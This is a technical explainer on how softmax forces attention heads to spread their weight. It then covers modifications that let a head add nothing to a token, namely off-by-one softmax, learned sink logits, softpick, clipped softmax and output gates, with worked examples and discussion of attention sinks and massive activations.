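# Softmax variants that let an attention head output nothing, and what they reveal about how heads behave

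## Attention heads, softmax, and the problem of having nothing to add

An attention head moves information from one position in a text to another inside a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. Large models have hundreds or thousands of heads. For each token (a word or a piece of a word), a head assigns a weight to every token it can see, and a function called softmax makes those weights add up to one, even when no visible token is relevant to what the head does. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways to lift that requirement. Some add a constant or a trained number to softmax's denominator, some replace softmax with a function that can return exact zeros, and some put a gate on the head's output. OpenAI's gpt-oss models already use one of these changes. The usual aim is to make training steadier or to produce a model that compresses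 well. Whether the changes also make heads easier for a person to understand depends on some details of what a head computes.

### One head, step by step

A transformer represents each token by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running version of this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds a result to it. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which work on each token separately, so one token's vector can affect another's only through attention heads.

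Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at token $i$. A head has four trained matrices. Three of them produce a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$ for every token. The attention score (or logit) for tokens $i$ and $j$ is the scaled dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the division because unscaled dot products did worse than a rival scoring method when $d_k$ was large. In models that generate text, a causal mask restricts token $i$ to itself and the tokens before it. Softmax then turns the row of scores into attention weights:

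$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}$$

The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. It then multiplies the average by its fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O$, and adds the result, $W_O r_i$, to the residual stream at token $i$.

Textbooks usually describe the last step differently, as stacking the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplying once by a large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is algebraically the same as computing each head's output separately and adding the outputs together. They also split a head into two parts: the queries and keys, which determine where it reads from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$, which determine what it carries over. An attention map, the grid of weights $A_{ij}$ that most visualisation tools display, shows only the first part.

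A head's output is added to $x_i$, so the head can leave $x_i$ almost unchanged by making $W_O r_i$ close to zero. A head that does this at some token abstains there, but softmax makes abstaining difficult.

### What softmax cannot express

Softmax divides each numerator by the sum of all the numerators, so a head's attention weights always sum to one. The head's output is therefore a weighted average of value vectors. This average is near zero only if the vectors happen to cancel or if nearly all the weight is on a token whose value vector is tiny.

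The second property is shift invariance. Adding a constant $c$ to every score in a row multiplies each exponential by the same factor $e^c$, which divides out. Scores of 3, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and so do scores of −97, −100 and −100. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) writes the property out in matrix form for attention. Adding the same bias vector $b$ to every key therefore has no effect, since it changes every score in row $i$ by the same amount, $q_i \cdot b / \sqrt{d_k}$.

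Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A query that matches every key badly therefore produces the same weights as one that matches every key well, provided the differences are the same. Uniformly low scores would be the natural signal for "no match", but softmax discards the overall level of the scores.

Miller's blog post *Attention Is Off By One* (2023), which popularised one of the modified formulas, says that as all $k$ scores in a row go to minus infinity, each weight tends to $1/k$ and not to zero. This is true if the scores fall together, but if one falls more slowly than the rest, its token ends up with all the weight. The weights sum to one in both cases, so Miller is still right that softmax "forces each attention head to make an annotation" even when it has nothing to contribute. He expects the problem to be worst in specialised heads, because many of the tokens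 they process are irrelevant to their narrow job.

### Attention sinks and the "no-op" reading

Researchers saw the effects of this constraint years before anyone attributed them to softmax. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments through BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions. BERT's input has a separator token at the end of each passage, and in layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to these separators. Most segments had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so an even spread would have given the separators about 1/64 of the attention.

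Clark and colleagues doubted that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to use, because heads processing the separator put more than 90% of their weight on the separators themselves. Head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10) links direct objects to their verbs, picking the right word 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for the best guess based on distance alone. Words that are not nouns have no such verb to find, and in this head they mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues therefore speculated that attention to the separator works as a "no-op", the programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. They then measured how strongly BERT's loss depended on each attention weight and found that, from layer 5 onwards, the gradient for weights on the separator was very small. This supports the no-op reading, but a gradient only covers small changes to a weight, so it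 gives little idea of what would happen if the separator were removed.

GPT-2, which reads from left to right, showed the same behaviour, but with the first token instead of the separator. Vig (2019), in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, noticed that many of its heads put all their attention on that token, and interpreted this as a null pattern that appears when the input lacks whatever the head detects. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that 57% of attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token, and that for some heads the share was above 97%. They judged this "null attention" uninformative and excluded it from their analysis.

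*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) later introduced the name that stuck, attention sink, for a token that draws a large share of attention from most queries whatever its content. The paper looked for a way to run language models on endless text. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, and the obvious way to save space is to keep only the most recent ones, but this makes predictions far worse. On one book, Llama-2-13B reached a perplexity of 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, and 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content. The paper attributes attention sinks to softmax's sum-to-one rule, and suggests that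 the first token is favoured because every later token can attend to it.

Removing a sink token can harm a model even if the token adds nothing, because softmax makes the remaining weights sum to one. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the sink and spreads 0.1 over everything else. Deleting the sink makes each of the other weights grow tenfold, so a head that added almost nothing now adds a mixture of other tokens at full strength. The sharp rise in perplexity is therefore compatible with the no-op reading, and the line-break result fits it well, but neither shows that every sink is a no-op.

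*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear example, a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. The apostrophe has the largest value vector in the example and the beginning-of-text token has the smallest, so the head adds almost nothing when the previous token isn't an apostrophe.

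### How large the effect is

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that 73.49% of all attention in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, goes to the first token. That token receives the most attention in 95.45% of all query-head pairs. After the model is fine-tuned to follow instructions, the first token still receives 70.13% of attention. In the older and smaller GPT2-Medium, the share is 52%.

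Many papers use a count of heads instead. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, first average the weight that a head places on the first token over all $T$ queries in a sequence, and then take the share of heads for which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A^{l,h}_{i1} > \epsilon\right]$$

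$L$ is the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads in each. The usual threshold is 0.3. Gu and colleagues concede that they have no principled basis for this number, but chose it because it is fairly strict and makes the result less dependent on sequence length, which they fix at 64 tokens for comparisons. On ordinary text they report sink rates of 77% for GPT2-XL, 92% for LLaMA2-7B and 99% for LLaMA3-8B. Random strings of tokens still give 91% in LLaMA3-8B, which is good evidence that sinks depend little on the content of the text.

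Sink rate and share of attention are easy to confuse, but the two can differ. A head that gives the first token 0.31 of its weight counts as much towards the sink rate as a head that gives it 0.99, so a model can have a sink rate near 100% while much of its attention goes elsewhere. Barbero and colleagues happen to report about 80% for both in the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters.

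### Massive activations and kurtosis

Sinks usually occur alongside a few enormous entries in the residual stream, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They count an entry as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median for that hidden state (the residual stream at a given layer). In one LLaMA2-7B example, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. That model has at most four massive activations among some 40,000 entries, always in the same two dimensions, and they occur on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. These activations appear abruptly after layer 2 and stay nearly constant until close to the final layer.

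Sun and colleagues then changed these values by hand. When they set the four entries to zero once, at the layer where they first appear, the model's perplexity went to infinity and its average accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set the entries to their average over many texts, almost nothing changed (accuracy was 68.94%). So the model depends on these values, but they act as constants and carry no information about the particular text.

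Massive activations are linked to attention through normalisation. Before a layer computes queries, keys and values, it divides the hidden state by its overall size. When one or two entries dominate that size, the others shrink towards zero, leaving something close to a fixed vector. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token has a huge hidden state but much shorter key and value vectors than other tokens. Its key still produces high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries. Since its value vector is short, a head can perform a no-op by putting most of its weight on this token, which adds almost nothing to the output. Researchers disagree about how closely massive activations and attention sinks are related. Sun and colleagues hold that massive activations cause attention to concentrate, while Kaul and colleagues treat sinks and outliers as separate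 problems with separate remedies.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, find that massive activations are still pervasive and trace their onset to a single channel in the input of one feed-forward layer. When the value in that channel is extreme enough, the layer's output contains massive activations.

To summarise how extreme a hidden state is, Kaul and colleagues use kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For entries $x$ with mean $\mu$,

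$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2]\right)^2}$$

Normally distributed values have a kurtosis of about 3. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is 1,227 on the first token and 55 on average. When one entry is far larger than the rest, kurtosis grows in proportion to the number of entries, so a wide model can reach higher values than a narrow one, and comparisons between models of different sizes need care.

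Outliers cause problems for low-precision storage, which divides the range between the smallest and largest values into a limited number of evenly spaced levels, 256 for 8-bit numbers. One value a thousand times larger than the rest stretches the range so much that nearly all the ordinary values round to the same level. Outliers can also overflow floating-point formats. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how activations in Google's Gemma-3 exceeded the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can hold, about 65,500, and became infinities.

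### Two heads, one map

Two heads can have identical attention maps but add vectors of very different lengths to the residual stream. For example, both might put 0.95 of their weight on the first token, which appears in each map as a single bright stripe down the first column. If that token's value vector, after the output projection, has length 0.1 in the first head and 5 in the second, the first head adds a vector of length 0.095, about as close to outputting nothing as softmax permits, and the second adds one fifty times as long.

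*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of head in the same trained image models and concludes that telling them apart requires examining the value vectors. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, includes in its definition of a sink token that it contributes little for the attention it draws. Anyone who uses that definition to identify sinks from an attention map alone is therefore assuming that those tokens contribute little. Fesser and colleagues define a sink only by its share of attention and leave its function open, which seems safer.

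In 2019, Vig suggested giving the model a dedicated null position to receive attention when a head has nothing useful to attend to. Vig was unsure whether this would improve performance, but expected it to make attention easier to interpret, since null attention would no longer be mixed up with real attention to the first token.

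## How each modification lets a head output nothing

Suppose a head can see four tokens, and for one query their scores are 2, 0.5, −1 and −3. One key matches the query fairly well. For another query the scores are −1, −2, −3 and −4, and none of the keys matches. Ideally the head would add something to the residual stream in the first case and almost nothing in the second. Softmax and five alternatives produce these weights:

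| Function | Weights for (2, 0.5, −1, −3) | Total | Weights for (−1, −2, −3, −4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.781, 0.174, 0.039, 0.005 | 1 | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 1 |
| Off-by-one softmax | 0.707, 0.158, 0.035, 0.005 | 0.904 | 0.234, 0.086, 0.032, 0.012 | 0.364 |
| Learned sink logit of 2 | 0.439, 0.098, 0.022, 0.003 | 0.561 | 0.046, 0.017, 0.006, 0.002 | 0.072 |
| Softpick | 0.741, 0.075, 0, 0 | 0.816 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
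| Clipped softmax (γ = −0.03, ζ = 1) | 0.775, 0.150, 0.010, 0 | 0.935 | 0.633, 0.214, 0.060, 0.003 | 0.910 |
| Softmax, then a gate of 0.1 | 0.078, 0.017, 0.004, 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.064, 0.024, 0.009, 0.003 | 0.1 |

The values of the sink logit, clipping strength and gate are arbitrary, and the last row shows softmax's weights after the gate has scaled them. The weights from off-by-one softmax, the learned sink logit and softpick have a much lower total for the second query because they depend on the overall level of the scores. Clipped softmax and the gate lower the total in other ways that don't depend on that level.

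### Off-by-one softmax

Write $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the scores of one query. Miller proposed adding 1 to softmax's denominator:

$$A_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{1 + \sum_{l} \exp(s_l)}$$

Since $\exp(0) = 1$, this is ordinary softmax over $n+1$ tokens, where the extra token always has a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. The extra token takes some of the attention weight but adds nothing to the output, which is why Miller originally wanted to call the function "ghostmax". A key of all zeros has a score of 0 with every query, so Xiao and colleagues describe the method, which they call "Zero Sink", as prepending a token whose key and value are both zero. Miller also suggested testing the idea without rewriting any attention code by putting a zero vector in front of every text. If no part of the network adds a bias, the vector stays zero through every layer and adds exactly 1 to the softmax denominator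 for each later token.

All the weights for a query share one denominator, so the added 1 cancels in their ratios. $A_j / A_k$ is still $\exp(s_j - s_k)$, and in the first example the best key gets about 4.5 times the weight of the second-best under both functions. Only the total changes. With $\text{LSE} = \ln \sum_l \exp(s_l)$, the log-sum-exp of the scores, the total is

$$\sum_j A_j = \frac{e^{\text{LSE}}}{1 + e^{\text{LSE}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{LSE}}} = \sigma(\text{LSE})$$

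where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Off-by-one softmax is therefore ordinary softmax multiplied by $\sigma(\text{LSE})$. The LSE is 2.25 in the first example and −0.56 in the second, which gives the totals of 0.90 and 0.36.

A low total attention weight guarantees a short output. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that if no value vector is longer than some $V_{\max}$, the output cannot be longer than $V_{\max}$ times the total weight. Lowering every score by $c$ multiplies $e^{\text{LSE}}$ by $e^{-c}$, which reduces the total weight, so a head can make this bound arbitrarily small without concentrating on any one token. Standard softmax doesn't allow this because it is shift-invariant, meaning that lowering every score by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged.

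Miller ran no experiments, but argued that softmax suits a forced choice among alternatives, whereas attention makes optional additions to a vector. Miller is 99.44% confident that the change will fix the outliers that make models hard to compress, and invites others to test it. Miller is too optimistic in expecting the normalisation after attention to make up for the slight shrinkage of the weights. Normalisation acts on the residual stream after every head has added to it, so it can't restore one head's share. Training can restore that share by enlarging $W_V$ or $W_O$.

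The post also notes, correctly, that the gradient is never zero. The derivative of weight $j$ with respect to score $k$ is $A_j(\delta_{jk} - A_k)$, where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. The form is the same as for softmax. Because the derivative is proportional to $A_j$, a head whose weights are all around 0.00001 at some token gets gradients of only about that size from that token.

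### Why longer texts make abstaining harder

Miller's main mathematical point is that all the weights go to zero as the scores go to minus infinity. How low the scores have to be depends on how many there are. If $n$ keys all have the same score $s$, then $\text{LSE} = s + \ln n$ and

$$\sum_j A_j = \frac{n e^{s}}{1 + n e^{s}}$$

Four keys with scores of −3 get a total weight of 0.17. With 4,096 keys at −3, the exponentials sum to 4,096 × 0.0498, or about 204, so the total weight is 204/205, or about 0.995. The ghost token still adds only 1 to the denominator, and thousands of poor matches together outweigh it. For $n$ keys with the same score $s$, the total weight drops to one half only at $s = -\ln n$, which is −1.4 for four keys and −8.3 for 4,096. A total weight of 1% with 4,096 keys requires scores of about −12.9.

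A head with off-by-one softmax can abstain in a long text only if irrelevant keys have very negative scores. If they score −3, the total attention weight barely changes when a matching key with a score of 5 is added, rising from 0.995 to 0.997. If they score −12, the total is 0.02 without the matching key and 0.99 with it. A head can learn to do this, but it then has to keep a gap of 17 between the scores of matching and irrelevant keys.

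### Learned sink logits

OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the 1 with the exponential of a trained number, one for each head:

$$A_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\exp(s_{\text{sink}}) + \sum_l \exp(s_l)}, \qquad \sum_j A_j = \sigma(\text{LSE} - s_{\text{sink}})$$

Off-by-one softmax is the special case $s_{\text{sink}} = 0$. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves the formula for the total attention weight by dividing numerator and denominator by the sum of the exponentials. Each weight then equals its softmax weight times $\sigma(\text{LSE} - s_{\text{sink}})$. The sink logit therefore acts as a threshold, and when the LSE equals it, each weight is half its softmax weight.

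According to *Heads of Security* (2026), gpt-oss appends $s_{\text{sink}}$ to the row of scores, applies softmax to all $n+1$ numbers, and discards the last weight without rescaling the rest. Softmax is still shift-invariant over all $n+1$ numbers, but adding a constant only to the scores of real tokens moves weight between those tokens and the sink.

A trained threshold only partly helps with long texts. With 4,096 keys at −3, a sink logit of 5.3 brings the total down to one half, but the same threshold is wrong for other lengths. If a head's total is one half with 128 keys, it is 0.97 with 4,096 keys at the same score, because the LSE has grown by $\ln 32$. The threshold also doesn't make a good match stand out. Adding one key at 5 to the 4,096 keys at −3 raises the total from 0.50 to only 0.63.

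The LSE depends on the number of keys as well as their scores. A single key with a score of 5 has an LSE of 5, while 4,096 keys with scores of −3 have an LSE of 5.3, so many poor matches can count for more than one good one. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* interprets the LSE as high when the scores are sharp and low when they are diffuse and many tokens contribute small amounts, so that the sink suppresses noisy layers. That interpretation is right when the number of keys is fixed, but it can fail when the number varies.

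The problem is smaller in layers with sliding-window attention, where each token attends only to the most recent few hundred tokens. The window caps the number of keys, so one threshold can suit nearly every position. These layers also need a learned sink more, since the first token soon falls outside the window and can't absorb the unused weight. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and *InfiX-V1* (2026) adopt the gpt-oss design in models that alternate between sliding-window and full attention. *InfiX-V1* describes the sink as a virtual token on which a head can put most of its weight when it has no update to make.

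The virtual token has no value vector, so weight on it adds nothing to the head's output. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) notes that a head therefore cannot use the sink to add a fixed vector, and hypothesises that gpt-oss still relies on massive activations at the first token to add one. *ReLIC* (2024), a study of reinforcement learning for simulated robots, uses a more general design, Sink-KV, which gives every attention layer a trained sink key and a trained sink value. Setting both to zero gives off-by-one softmax. A trained key makes the threshold depend on the query, and a trained value lets a head add a constant vector when no token matches the query.

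Su and colleagues group denominator terms and key biases together as "learnable attention bias". Their formula for a key bias adds a matrix to the existing keys. This alone can't reduce the total weight on the real tokens, because softmax still makes those weights sum to one. A key bias takes weight away from the real tokens only if it adds an extra key, whose value is zero or negligible.

### The gate inside ordinary softmax

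An ordinary softmax head with a no-op sink already does something very similar, as Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show. Suppose the first token is the sink and its value vector is zero. It then drops out of the output, and only the terms from the second token onwards remain. Let $\tilde{A}_{ij} = A_{ij}/(1 - A_{i1})$ be the weights that softmax would give those tokens if the sink were absent. They sum to one, and the head's weighted average of values becomes

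$$r_i = \sum_{j \ge 2} A_{ij} v_j = (1 - A_{i1}) \sum_{j \ge 2} \tilde{A}_{ij} v_j$$

The factor $1 - A_{i1}$ scales the output of a sink-free head, just as a gate would. Writing out the softmax formula for $A_{i1}$ shows that this implicit gate is also a sigmoid:

$$1 - A_{i1} = \frac{\sum_{j \ge 2} \exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(s_{i1}) + \sum_{j \ge 2} \exp(s_{ij})} = \sigma(\text{LSE}_{j \ge 2} - s_{i1})$$

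For example, if a token with a score of 2 and a zero value vector is added in front of the four tokens that scored −1, −2, −3 and −4, ordinary softmax gives it a weight of 0.928. The other four share the remaining 0.072, exactly as they do with a learned sink logit of 2.

The rearrangement is exact, but $v_1 = 0$ is an assumption. If $v_1$ is not zero, the output also includes $A_{i1} v_1$, which grows as the implicit gate closes. A head with a broadcast sink (one whose value vector has an ordinary size) therefore adds more of that vector as its gate approaches zero, so it is not abstaining.

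In gpt-oss, the threshold is a learned sink logit, which is the same for every token once training ends. An ordinary head's threshold is $s_{i1} = q_i \cdot k_1 / \sqrt{d_k}$, which depends on the query and so on the current token. Ordinary softmax is more flexible in this respect, but it has to give a real token an unusual key and a tiny value, which leaves that token of little use to the head for anything else.

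Fu and colleagues compare the heads in a layer to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router activates a few subnetworks for each token, and treat the implicit gate as the router. They measure a head's importance by averaging its gate over many tokens. This average is easy to compute, but it doesn't account for the length of the value vectors, so a head can have a gate near 1 and still add very little. They also acknowledge that a head may have several sinks, in which case the gate is one minus their combined weight, and suggest identifying sinks by a high attention weight together with a small value vector. DeepSeek-V4 has more than one sink, since its first token still receives substantial attention alongside a learned sink.

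Fast attention code such as FlashAttention never stores the full grid of weights, but it returns the LSE. Fu and colleagues therefore use the identity to compute the learned-sink output without any special code, by running standard attention and multiplying the result by $\sigma(\text{LSE} - s_{\text{sink}})$.

### Softpick

The functions above can approach a total of zero but never reach it. *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) modifies softmax piece by piece until exact zeros are possible.

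They begin by subtracting 1 from each exponential. The result, $e^{s_j} - 1$, is positive for positive scores, zero at a score of zero, and between −1 and 0 for negative scores. They then replace the negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. Doing this in both numerator and denominator gives a rectified softmax:

$$A_j = \frac{\text{ReLU}(e^{s_j} - 1)}{\sum_l \text{ReLU}(e^{s_l} - 1)}$$

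This version lets a head output nothing, but the switch is abrupt. The attention weights sum to 0 if every score is negative, and to 1 as soon as one score rises above zero. Negative scores also never receive a gradient, since they appear in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Zuhri and colleagues trained a model with a similar function, and it performed worse than the softmax model and still had attention sinks.

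Their last change is to use absolute values in the denominator:

$$A_j = \frac{\text{ReLU}(e^{s_j} - 1)}{\sum_l |e^{s_l} - 1|}$$

This is softpick. In practice, the code adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and divides the numerator and denominator by the largest exponential to avoid overflow. Let $P$ be the sum of $e^{s_l} - 1$ over the positive scores and $N$ the sum of $1 - e^{s_l}$ over the negative ones. The total weight is then $P/(P+N)$. In the first example, $P$ is 7.04 and $N$ is 1.58, so the total weight is 0.816. In the second example, no score is positive, so $P$ and all the weights are zero.

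Unlike a denominator term, softpick changes the ratios between weights. The best key in the first example gets almost ten times the weight of the second-best, compared with 4.5 times under softmax. Softpick also treats zero as a special score, so it is not shift-invariant.

The Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every weight with respect to every score, shows how such a head learns. Let $D$ be the denominator. Raising $s_k$ changes $D$ at the rate $e^{s_k}$ if $s_k$ is positive and $-e^{s_k}$ if it is negative, and changes the numerator of $A_j$ only if $j = k$ and the score is positive. The quotient rule gives

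$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_k} = \frac{e^{s_k}}{D}\left(\delta_{jk}\,\text{step}(s_j) - \text{sign}(s_k)\,A_j\right)$$

where step is 1 for positive scores and 0 otherwise. Now suppose that every score for some query is negative. Then $\text{step}(s_j)$ is 0 for every $j$, and so is $A_j$. Both terms in the brackets vanish, and with them the whole Jacobian, so no gradient reaches any of the scores.

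Zuhri and colleagues introduced the absolute value so that gradients could flow even to negative scores. That works only if at least one score in the row is positive. When none is, the query and key matrices get no gradient from that token, and neither do the value and output matrices, because the weights that multiply the values are zero. The head can still recover through other tokens where some key has a positive score. If it has no positive score on any text, it can recover only if changes in other layers alter its inputs. Zuhri and colleagues find many dead heads in their trained models, although the number falls as training goes on.

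When some keys do match, softpick has another odd property, which is that raising an irrelevant key's negative score increases the weight on a relevant key. For a negative $s_k$ and a different, positive $s_j$, the derivative of $A_j$ with respect to $s_k$ is $+e^{s_k} A_j / D$, whereas under softmax it is negative. If the third score in the first example goes from −1 to −0.5, the best key's weight rises from 0.741 to 0.762 under softpick and falls from 0.781 to 0.762 under softmax. A negative score increases softpick's denominator by an amount that approaches 1 as the score falls, so an irrelevant key does the least harm when its score is exactly zero.

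In a long text these contributions add up. If one relevant key scores 5 and 4,000 others score −3, the relevant key's softpick numerator is $e^5 - 1$, or about 147. Each of the other keys adds 0.95 to the denominator, for a total of 3,801, so the relevant key's weight is 147/3,948, about 0.037. Its softmax weight would be 0.43. Lowering the other scores to −10 raises the softmax weight to 0.999 but slightly lowers the softpick weight, to 0.036. With the others at −3, the relevant key needs a score of about 8.2 to get a softpick weight of one half.

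Zuhri and colleagues call this "underscoring" and suspect it is one reason their larger model did worse than its softmax counterpart. In this example, the softmax head gives 57% of its weight to irrelevant values, whereas the softpick head adds only the relevant value but scales it down to a very small vector. Larger weights in the value or output matrices could compensate, but the right correction depends on the number of irrelevant keys, which varies from token to token.

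Softpick and off-by-one softmax therefore have opposite problems with long contexts. Given 4,096 keys that all score −3, a softpick head outputs zero, while an off-by-one head gives them a total weight of almost 1. When only one key among thousands matches, the off-by-one head still produces a strong output, but the softpick head produces a faint one.

### Clipped softmax

A month before Miller's post, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) proposed two ways to help heads do nothing in *Quantizable Transformers*. They found that in BERT's no-op heads, the tokens that draw the weight have small value vectors. Softmax would need an infinite gap between scores to reduce every other weight to exactly zero. Even to leave 127 other tokens with a combined 0.1% of the weight, the sink's score has to be about 11.8 above theirs. The gradient is also never exactly zero, so training keeps widening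 the gap, and they argue that this produces the outliers in earlier layers.

Their first remedy stretches softmax's output slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then cuts off the excess:

$$A_j = \text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,\text{softmax}(s)_j + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \gamma \le 0,\; \zeta \ge 1$$

Any softmax weight below $-\gamma/(\zeta - \gamma)$ becomes exactly 0, and any weight above $(1-\gamma)/(\zeta-\gamma)$ becomes exactly 1. With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, the lower cut-off is about 0.029. Only the lower cut-off mattered for outliers, so the paper keeps $\zeta$ at 1. Because the average weight in a row of $T$ tokens is $1/T$, the paper also sets $\gamma = -\alpha/T$ so that the cut-off depends on sequence length.

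Clipped softmax starts from softmax's weights, so it is still shift-invariant, and lowering every score by the same amount does not change its output. The totals of 0.93 and 0.91 in the two examples differ only because the weights are spread differently. A head can abstain by using a sink as before, now with a finite gap between scores, or by spreading its weight so thinly that every weight falls below the cut-off. An even spread over 128 tokens gives each of them 0.008, which clips to zero. Spreading the weight fails near the start of a text in a left-to-right model, because an even spread over only 20 visible tokens gives each 0.05 and leaves a total of 0.43 after clipping.

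Miller dismissed clipped softmax because a clipped weight has no gradient. Bondarenko and colleagues list this as an advantage, because the pressure that drives scores apart and creates outliers disappears once a weight reaches zero. Both points are correct. A head with every weight clipped does get no gradient from that token, just like a softpick head whose scores are all negative.

### Output gates

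The second remedy in *Quantizable Transformers* leaves softmax alone and multiplies its result by a number between 0 and 1. For head output $W_O r_i$, the gated version is

$$g_i\, W_O r_i, \qquad g_i = \sigma(z_i), \qquad z_i = w \cdot x_i + b$$

with a separate trained vector $w$ and bias $b$ for each head. The sigmoid never quite reaches 0, but $z_i = -4.6$ is enough to cut the output to 1%. The bias sets how far open the gates are when training begins. Since $g_i$ multiplies the whole output, it also multiplies the gradients that reach the attention scores and the values, so a nearly closed gate slows the head's learning from that token without stopping it.

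Bondarenko and colleagues feed each gate only a slice of $x_i$ as long as one head's vectors, which is 64 numbers in BERT-base. This adds 65 parameters per head and 9,360 in the whole model, less than 0.009% of its size. That is far fewer than the "millions of new parameters" Miller objected to in gated attention.

The gates in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) read the full hidden state after the layer's normalisation. In a model with 15 billion parameters, one gate per head adds 1.6 million parameters, and one gate per dimension of each head's output adds 201 million. The per-dimension version replaces the single number $g_i$ with a vector and multiplies $r_i$ by it entry by entry, before the output projection. This lets a head suppress part of its output and keep the rest.

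Qiu and colleagues also tried gates in other places, such as on the value vectors. A value gate is computed from the token that supplies the information, so it can suppress an uninformative token for all later queries, but it can't make a head output nothing at one query and not at another. An output gate can do this because it is computed from the token that receives the information.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model from the company StepFun, shows that an output gate can also take the form of a sink. Let $Z_i = \sum_l \exp(s_{il})$ be softmax's denominator. Since $\sigma(z_i) = 1/(1 + e^{-z_i})$, the gated average of values is

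$$g_i r_i = \sum_j \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{Z_i + e^{-z_i} Z_i}\, v_j$$

The extra term in the denominator, $e^{-z_i} Z_i$, plays the part of $\exp(s_{\text{sink}})$ in gpt-oss, but it changes with the input. *Step 3.5 Flash* accordingly describes the gate as an input-dependent sink token. (Its formula uses one letter for both the gate and the value before the sigmoid; here $z_i$ is the value before the sigmoid.)

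This sink is unusual because its score, the logarithm of the extra term, is $\text{LSE}_i - z_i$, which rises and falls with the log-sum-exp of the real tokens' scores. If every key's score rises by the same amount, the sink's score rises by that amount too, and the total weight on the real tokens stays at $\sigma(z_i)$.

### Does the match or the current token decide?

Apart from softpick and clipped softmax, all these mechanisms follow one formula. The total weight on tokens other than the sink is $\sigma(\text{LSE}_i - \theta_i)$, and only the threshold $\theta_i$ differs:

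| Mechanism | Threshold $\theta_i$ |
|---|---|
| Off-by-one softmax | 0 |
| Learned sink logit | $s_{\text{sink}}$, fixed after training |
| Ordinary softmax with a zero-value first token | $q_i \cdot k_1 / \sqrt{d_k}$ |
| Output gate, one per head | $\text{LSE}_i - z_i$ |

For ordinary softmax, the log-sum-exp (LSE) is computed without the first token. When a term is added to the denominator, whether a head outputs nothing depends on how well the keys match the query. With an output gate, the LSE cancels, and this depends only on the current token's vector.

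Two heads from older models show when a denominator term or an output gate is useful. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that acts only when the previous token is an apostrophe. In the first layer, $x_i$ contains nothing about the previous token, so an output gate can't depend on whether that token is an apostrophe. A denominator term handles this case easily because it lets the head output nothing when no apostrophe's key matches. A gate is a better fit for the BERT head that Clark and colleagues studied, which links direct objects to their verbs. The current word's vector can record whether it is a noun, so a gate could close for all other words even if some verb happened to match.

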